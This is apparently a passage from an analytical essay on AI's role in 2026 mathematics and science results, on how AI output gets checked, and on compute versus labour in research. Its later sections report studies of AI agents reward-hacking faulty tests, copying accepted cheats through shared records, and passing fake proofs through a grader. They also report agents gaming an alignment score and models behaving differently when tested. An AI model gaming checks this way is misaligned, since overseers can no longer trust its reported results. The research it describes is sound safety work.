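Much of the insight came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine describes their method as combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into an "infinite cascade" that contains a singularity. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the techniques in his 2021 doctoral thesis, when most specialists relied on computer simulations. By 2023 the pair had used them to make a version of the Euler equations blow up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the Clay problem, so the remaining task was to find a cascade whose total force was smooth.

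Two others, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on that task, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow until a breakthrough in mid-August. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up. They announced it late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result.

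Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and reported getting no answer. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Sam Altman as saying the two approaches appear different.

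According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. However, its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to the result on the Euler equations with a force.

Whatever happened with the data, the agents could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Nobody knows whether 10,000 agents could have solved the problem without their method. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore better evidence that computation can complete a promising line of research than that it can start one. The Euler result may be better evidence of originality, and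 it used about a hundredth as many agents.

### Better models or more agents

Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI gives most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof to the underlying model and less than 10% to the use of many agents. His view is notable because he specialises in getting agents to work together, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in advertising a powerful model.

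The formula shows why Brown could be right. When success is unlikely, the chance of at least one success is roughly k times p, so a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt helps as much as running ten times as many agents. OpenAI had already spent millions of dollars running 10,000 agents, and running a thousand times as many would have cost billions. A better model might raise p on a hard problem a thousandfold or more, especially if p had been close to zero.

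The Euler run supports Brown's view, since a small team with the same kind of model solved a famous problem. But OpenAI never gave Navier–Stokes to 100 agents, or to 10,000 agents running an older model, so nobody can say precisely how much of the result was due to the model and how much to the number of agents.

If Brown is right, a programme can rent more copies of today's best model, within the limits of the chip supply, but it has to wait for AI developers to produce a better one. Better models come partly from the enormous amounts of computation used in training. They also depend on the developers' experiments and ideas, which an outside programme can't order in advance.

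### Ten Balabans

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, this one about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions about three of the four fundamental forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory is consistent without approximations and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. According to Mint, OpenAI's model proved only the first part. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied that the formal proof, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the problem.

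The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

This is the clearest case of a labour shortage among the famous results of 2026. If Witten is right, the approach was known for about 40 years, but too few people could carry it out. The case for buying computation is strongest in that situation. At a parallelisation exponent of 0.6, ten researchers like Balaban would have worked about four times as fast as one, so Witten's date is plausible if Balaban alone would have needed about another 40 years.

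Even so, the scarce labour Witten asked for was extremely skilled, and agents could provide it only once a model was good enough to follow and extend Balaban's work. Nobody could have predicted when that would happen from a count of researcher-equivalents based on debugging tasks.

Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". If agents prove the mass gap soon without a human programme to build on, the view that they mainly complete other people's ideas will look much weaker. Witten was rightly cautious about his guess, since AI had overtaken several experts' forecasts that year.

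### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question that Erdős had asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs would grow no faster than n^(1 + ε) for any ε above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

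The model began from Erdős's square grid, whose points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It replaced these numbers with a sequence of ever larger and more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but they were surprised that the sequences could answer a question about points on a plane.

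Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains in Alon and colleagues why people had missed this solution. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough of the relevant theory. If one expert in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. These invented numbers illustrate how a problem can go unsolved for 80 years even if solving it requires no single great leap.

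Gowers reaches a similar conclusion by listing the hints an expert would need. The first, to look for a counterexample, would take about one bit to convey but be worth more, since Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. A second generic hint would lead the expert to generalise the grid. A third, to try larger and larger number systems of a certain type, would get them much further. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a considerably longer one.

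Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks the result shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bubeck was more modest, telling Scientific American that OpenAI's own model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

Most of the evidence suggests that the model succeeded through persistence and wide knowledge more than deep insight. The hints were probably short enough for a search to find, and the model could draw on number theory that most geometers didn't know. But its answer gave other people an insight they could use. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used such techniques to disprove a version of another famous Erdős conjecture. A search can therefore produce an idea that shortens later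 searches.

### An opening that people had overlooked

Erdős problem 1196 is less famous but gives stronger evidence of insight. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that when all the numbers in such a set are very large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in the set can exceed 1 by only a tiny amount. The best result before 2026, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, had lowered the proven limit to about 1.4.

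The first proof came from GPT-5.4 Pro, a publicly available model, working on its own. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the method they developed from it in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The method starts with a large number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors until only 1 is left. Each number in the resulting chain divides the ones before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of reaching the different members therefore cannot add up to more than 1. With the right probabilities for each division, these chances closely match the weights, which gives the limit Erdős wanted.

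Earlier work had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, turning 12 into 4, then 2, then 1. In the new method, 12 becomes 4 with a probability of about 44%, and 6 or 3 with a probability of 28% each. Mathematicians seem to have overlooked this apparently small change since Erdős's original paper of 1935. They had all started the same way for 90 years, and many more attempts in the same style would not have found the new method.

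The new method counts as an insight because it shortens the search for several other results. The paper uses it to prove a second conjecture from 1966, to shorten the proof of a theorem that Lichtman published in 2023, and to settle a revised form of a conjecture that specialists regarded as central to the subject.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures without help, but the human authors contributed the central idea in the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, and they wrote and checked the final versions of everything. Eight people, including Lichtman and Terence Tao, recognised how widely the model's good idea applied. According to Quanta Magazine, the eight included Price and Barreto, the amateurs who had worked on GPT-5.2's blind spot. By Price's account, Price could not have verified the solutions alone.

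### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if such a formula passes a certain test based on calculus, then another formula of the same kind will reverse it. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's top model had found a counterexample. According to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had verified it by the next morning in London.

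In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force, generating and testing formulas by computer, would be highly unlikely to find it. Something must therefore have guided the search, perhaps a new idea, a clever use of known algebra or a long series of failures that narrowed the field. The finished formula looks the same in all three cases, so it cannot show whether labour or insight produced it.

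### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known set of simple exceptions. This would tightly limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with Claude, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

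An earlier attempt had failed to produce a proof. Scientific American reported in August that a team at Anthropic had given Claude the problem, which most serious mathematicians avoided as a waste of their time. This was a reasonable use of cheap labour, since a model loses nothing by working on a hopeless problem.

The next step came from OpenAI, which announced on 6 October that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement rules out zeros in part of the region where Riemann said there were none. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said the proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with but had not managed to put together. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to 16 November, about six weeks.

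In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes important contributions from both himself and Claude. He had been combining two very different ideas, one of which was already new, in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, where Claude produced dozens of steps that left him "in awe".

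Alpöge's example involves an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The argument counts some zeros more than once, using a property called multiplicity, which is easy to define for functions but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and proposed that a sum of length X would need a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

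On this account, both Alpöge and Claude contributed insights. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has not revealed the prompts or the amount of compute. Outsiders cannot tell whether the theta-lift idea was Claude's first suggestion or the best of 100,000, or how well Claude would have done with a less expert guide. In Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

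The proof does not yet settle the question. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. If mathematicians extract a method that makes other problems easier, as they did with Erdős problem 1196, the case for insight will be much stronger.

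Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, also has a rival proof, which he worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as an unfinished draft of about 900 pages that mathematicians are still working through. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and free of major gaps, and says its approach is completely different. If it is correct, one exceptional person could solve the problem given enough time, and Claude's main advantage may have been speed, which would still be valuable to a programme with a deadline.

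### How often the search fails

Famous successes are weak evidence about p, because laboratories try many problems and the public hears mostly about those they solve. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October 2026, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems it tried. Google DeepMind has given both figures for two smaller efforts, according to Quanta Magazine. In January a team used the company's Gemini model to examine 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another team's best agent solved nine of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

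If that cost was about $300 and applies to every problem the agent tried, each solution cost about $12,000. This is cheap for a new theorem. But the agent solved only 2.5% of the problems, and that rate doesn't show how many it would have solved if the team had spent ten times as much. It might have solved some of the other 344 with a few more attempts, while for others its chance of success per attempt may have been practically zero. Later models probably solved some of them, as they solved many harder problems that year.

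Mathematicians can also learn a great deal from whichever nine problems an agent happens to solve. OpenAI was similarly free to choose its problem in September, when it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved the related Euler problem. An engineering programme usually needs to answer a particular question, such as why its fuel pump keeps cracking, and solving nine other problems will not help unless one of the solutions lets the engineers design around the pump. A programme can choose problems by what its agents can solve only where it has several routes to the same goal.

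## Checking the work

A search keeps whatever passes its test, so its results can be no better than the test. If engineers cannot tell a sound pump design from a bad one, a million designs are no more useful to them than one picked at random.

AI has greatly reduced the work of proposing ideas, but not the work of testing most of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent nearly ten years finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because the team had already done the experiments. A team that started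 from the list would have avoided years of wrong guesses, but would still have had to test the explanations on it.

Checkers, the means of telling good results from bad ones, differ greatly in strength. A strong checker rarely passes bad work, gives results quickly and measures what the programme is meant to achieve. Proof assistants come closest to this. Checking is weakest for goals where nobody can tell success from failure for years.

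### Proofs and their statements

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs against fixed logical rules. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed. This is why 1,000 agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem without a person reading their work as they went.

Lean has had bugs, however, and an agent that found one could in principle use it to prove anything. The Next Web reports that Kevin Buzzard looked for such cheating in Anthropic's first proof of the theorem. Buzzard compiled the code, then asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent listed about 100 lines, which defined a harmless shortcut. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. Buzzard did not have to read 13 million lines to conclude that a hack was extremely unlikely.

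People still have to decide whether a formal statement means what it should. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, whose statement takes one line, but the Yang–Mills result needed a committee of physicists. In a large body of work, the definitions can also be wrong, and Lean will accept an unsuitable definition as long as the theorems follow from it. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how Axiom Math's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, worried that the definitions might "fight with each other".

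Engineers use similar methods to confirm that chip designs work. A rocket programme could have agents prove that its flight software never lets the pressure in a fuel tank exceed a set limit. The proof would be of little use if the limit were too high, and finding the right limit requires tests on real tanks.

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, for which checkers are weaker. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with one that reads them and sends back any flaws it finds. In a February 2026 challenge, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems, the best result of any entrant. A checking model can assess arguments that nobody has formalised, but it can miss a mistake in a plausible one.

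### A compiler and an operating system

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They are fast and use few resources, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment that relied mostly on tests to supervise AI agents. In February 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks and just under $20,000 writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code and 140 million output tokens, which convert to 18 to 175 days of one person's work at METR's rates.

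Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' working environment, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. The compiler eventually passed 99% of most standard test suites. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

The tests also determined whether the agents could work in parallel. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent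 could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

The agents could check their results against correct ones from GCC, a compiler that people had developed over decades. The builders of an entirely new machine would have no such reference.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, but it could not replace GCC. For one type, it relied on GCC to produce the code for an early stage of starting the computer, because its own version exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allowed 32. It also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with limited success, and worried that people could easily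 see tests pass and assume the job was done.

In November, Anthropic reported a much larger project. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows, login screen and installer.

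Outsiders have much less evidence about this system than about the compiler. Carlini published the compiler's source code, so anyone can run it on a new program. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released neither the operating system nor its source code, and had not specified the laptop, so nobody outside could judge the code's quality or security. A demonstration can show that a login screen appears, but finding out whether an attacker could get past it takes a much longer investigation. The operating system is impressive evidence of how much agents can build in eight days, but the compiler gives an engineering programme better evidence of how well such work holds up.

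### Scores from a simulation

A simulation can score designs that nobody has built. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs only a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to produce the next generation. The company has used it to help design its own AI chips. In materials science, the company treats the top-scoring candidates as leads, since someone still has to make and measure each substance.

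The more designs a programme tests in a simulator, the more the simulator's errors matter. Suppose 1,000 engine designs are equally good, and the simulator's scores vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest-scoring design will look about 32% better than average. With a million designs, the winner will look about 49% better, although it is still no better than the others. Real designs do differ, so a high score is usually some evidence of a better design, but part of the increase in the top score from a larger search comes from larger errors.

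### Waiting for an expert

When no program can check the work, experts have to read it, and more chips do not give them more time. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead Co-Scientist, says one invented claim on page 10 can ruin a whole AI-generated report. It may take a specialist to notice such a claim.

Even formal mathematics has this problem. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but Mathlib's reviewers also have to decide whether its definitions and methods will be useful to other mathematicians. The library has about 3,000 open submissions, more than 600 of them in active review. Its maintainers do not accept reviews by AI, and reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. As a result, none of Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat can currently enter the library.

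OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October added to the work that needs checking. Mehta counts 719 manuscripts in it and notes that even the computer checks on such results can go wrong. If one specialist needed a week (a guess) to understand each manuscript, reading them all would take more than 14 working years. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

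The preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152. The limit affects only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so it cannot do much about growth that comes from many scientists each writing slightly more.

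Reviewers also can no longer sort papers quickly by how well they are written. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of over two million preprints, which found that scientists who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts. Complex writing used to make publication more likely, but in papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of being published. A reviewer who once rejected clumsily written papers after a page may now have to follow the whole argument.

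*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the shrinking backlogs suggest that AI can also speed up testing or help people discard bad ideas. But growing backlogs were more common, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

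Office workers report something similar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), 6,000 workers who used AI estimated that it saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. Unless the 11 hours already account for this, more than half of the saving disappears. About 41% admitted that they sometimes handed in AI-generated work they could not explain, which leaves someone else to check it. An AI company sponsors the institute behind the survey, so the institute had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

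### A hundred times as many proposals

Suppose a programme receives ten proposals a week, one of which is good. For simplicity, assume its reviewers never make a mistake. They have 40 hours a week and need four hours for each proposal, so they read all ten and find the good one.

Suppose reviewers can read ten proposals a week, and a tenth of the proposals are good. AI then raises the number of proposals from ten a week to 1,000, but the reviewers still have time for only ten. If a tenth are still good, the reviewers still find about one good proposal a week. If the new proposals are worse and only 1% of the total are good, they find about one every ten weeks.

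The programme next adds an automatic filter that passes 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. It lets through 9 of the 10 good proposals and about 50 of the 990 bad ones. About 15% of the proposals that reach the reviewers are now good, so reviewers find about 1.5 good proposals a week in their ten reviews.

| Situation | Proposals a week | Good proposals | Proposals left for reviewers | Good proposals found a week |
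|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| With AI, same quality, no filter | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| With AI, lower quality, no filter | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Filter passes 5% of bad proposals | 1,000 | 10 | 58 | 1.5 |
| Filter passes 0.1% of bad proposals | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the 5% filter, the programme has 100 times as many proposals but only about 50% more good results. Another tenfold increase in proposals would not add any more good results, because the reviewers would still read ten a week and 15% of those would still be good. Reducing the filter's error rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the output sixfold. At this stage, computing power is therefore far more useful for improving the filter than for generating more proposals.

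The programme could also dismiss its reviewers and accept everything that passed the 5% filter. It would then get nine good results a week, mixed with about 50 bad ones. This might be tolerable for ideas that are easy to try, but not for rocket parts.

A filter that ranks proposals is more useful than one that only passes or rejects them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing which proposals to pursue by their plausibility, their cost and how much their results would reduce uncertainty. Confidence estimates help too. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein shape, so biologists know which parts to check by other methods. Nobody has yet made such estimates reliable for scientific reasoning in general.

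The example also assumes that each bad proposal is submitted only once. If an agent can revise a bad proposal and submit it 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of passing each time, the proposal has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Agents that know how the filter works can do much better.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is when a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn this from one another. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions to follow the rules and report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

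Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not see it.

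When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Better checking did not stop cheats from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected. The reviewer would probably have caught most of the copies too, but the agents would have wasted their effort, and each copy would have given the cheat another chance to be approved.

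Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

It is less clear whether the habit lasts. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted broke the rules, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

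Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models. Vaid also mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

No honest solution could pass the tests in these experiments, so the agents had more reason to cheat than they would if they could pass honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they do not measure how often one appears in ordinary work. Still, a large project will have some faulty tests, and agents told to finish will sometimes encounter them.

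*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), as summarised by tbreak, describes something similar in a team of agents working on mathematical proofs. The agents solved 37 problems honestly before one found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and they cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, which would have looked like a sudden breakthrough on a progress chart. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fake proofs or warning the others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

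A filter with a 5% error rate is tolerable if errors are independent, but in a programme that uses many agents, one accepted cheat can turn most of a team's later work into copies of the same error. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Early warnings also help. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Dividing agents into separate teams would limit how far a cheat could spread, and it also improved results on several benchmarks.

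### Automating alignment research

Some goals can't be checked in time to guide the work. Engineers designing a nuclear waste container cannot wait thousands of years to see whether it leaks. They test samples for a few years under harsh conditions and rely on theory for the rest.

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, has a similar difficulty. A method may work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers have therefore begun to automate the parts of this research where they can make sure they know the right answer.

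Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes agents that investigated a model researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigation found the root cause 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. The researchers could calculate these percentages because they had planted the flaw. When an agent finds nothing wrong with an ordinary new model, nobody knows whether the model is safe or the agent has missed something.

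In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This setup imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability each method recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

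This is strong evidence that agents can outdo people on an alignment problem that has a reliable score. The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the intended problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer without using the weak model. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on programming. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

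Anthropic could find these weaknesses because it had the correct answers to the test questions. People supervising a model better than them at everything would not have such answers, and running more agents would not supply them.

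## Whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments

Thinking can sometimes replace an experiment, but some questions require one. At Los Alamos, calculations replaced many live tests of implosion, but ruling out a gun-type plutonium bomb took a measurement.

Economists have recently studied this trade-off in AI research, where a typical experiment is to train a model with some change to the usual method and see whether it does better. These runs use experiment compute, which is the compute spent on testing ideas rather than on running the AI that thinks of them. Much of the debate is about whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If progress depends on experiments, a fixed stock of chips might prevent such an explosion.

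### A formula with two inputs

Economists often use the following formula for producing something from two inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For research, K is the amount of experimentation, L is the amount of cognitive labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ. The two are related by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

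If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiments, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more experiments per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). When σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of experimentation, and hiring more researchers without running more experiments achieves nothing.

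Suppose a laboratory's K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1. If γ is 0.5, 1% more of either input raises F by about 0.5%. The laboratory then multiplies L by 1,000 and keeps K the same. If ρ is −0.4, L^ρ is about 0.063, and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.063)^(−2.5), or about 4.9. Adding more labour shrinks L^ρ towards zero, so F can never exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If σ is instead 2.58, ρ is about 0.61 and L^ρ is about 69, so F is about 330 and continues to rise without limit as L grows.

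| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

The ceiling also depends on the weight γ. At a ρ of −0.4, increasing γ from a half to two-thirds would lower the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8. Models of research usually also raise F to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent, which reduces the gains further when λ is below 1.

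### What four AI companies bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. The estimate uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do, which let them estimate σ from how the mix changed as prices changed.

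Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different definition of K, because experiments may have to grow with AI models to show anything useful about the next model. They divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, which gives the number of experiments it could run at the scale of those models. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

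The same purchases can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls tenfold, and a company buys 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in raw compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is 3. But suppose its largest model also needs 1,000 times as much compute as before. An experiment at that scale now costs 100 times as much, yet the company runs as many per employee as it used to. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because the company has not replaced any of them with labour despite their higher price.

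The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. The higher estimate is more relevant if researchers can learn what they need from small training runs, and the lower one if they have to test ideas at nearly full size. An engineering programme with a fixed goal may be better off than an AI developer, because the system it has to test, such as a rocket, does not become 1,000 times larger during development.

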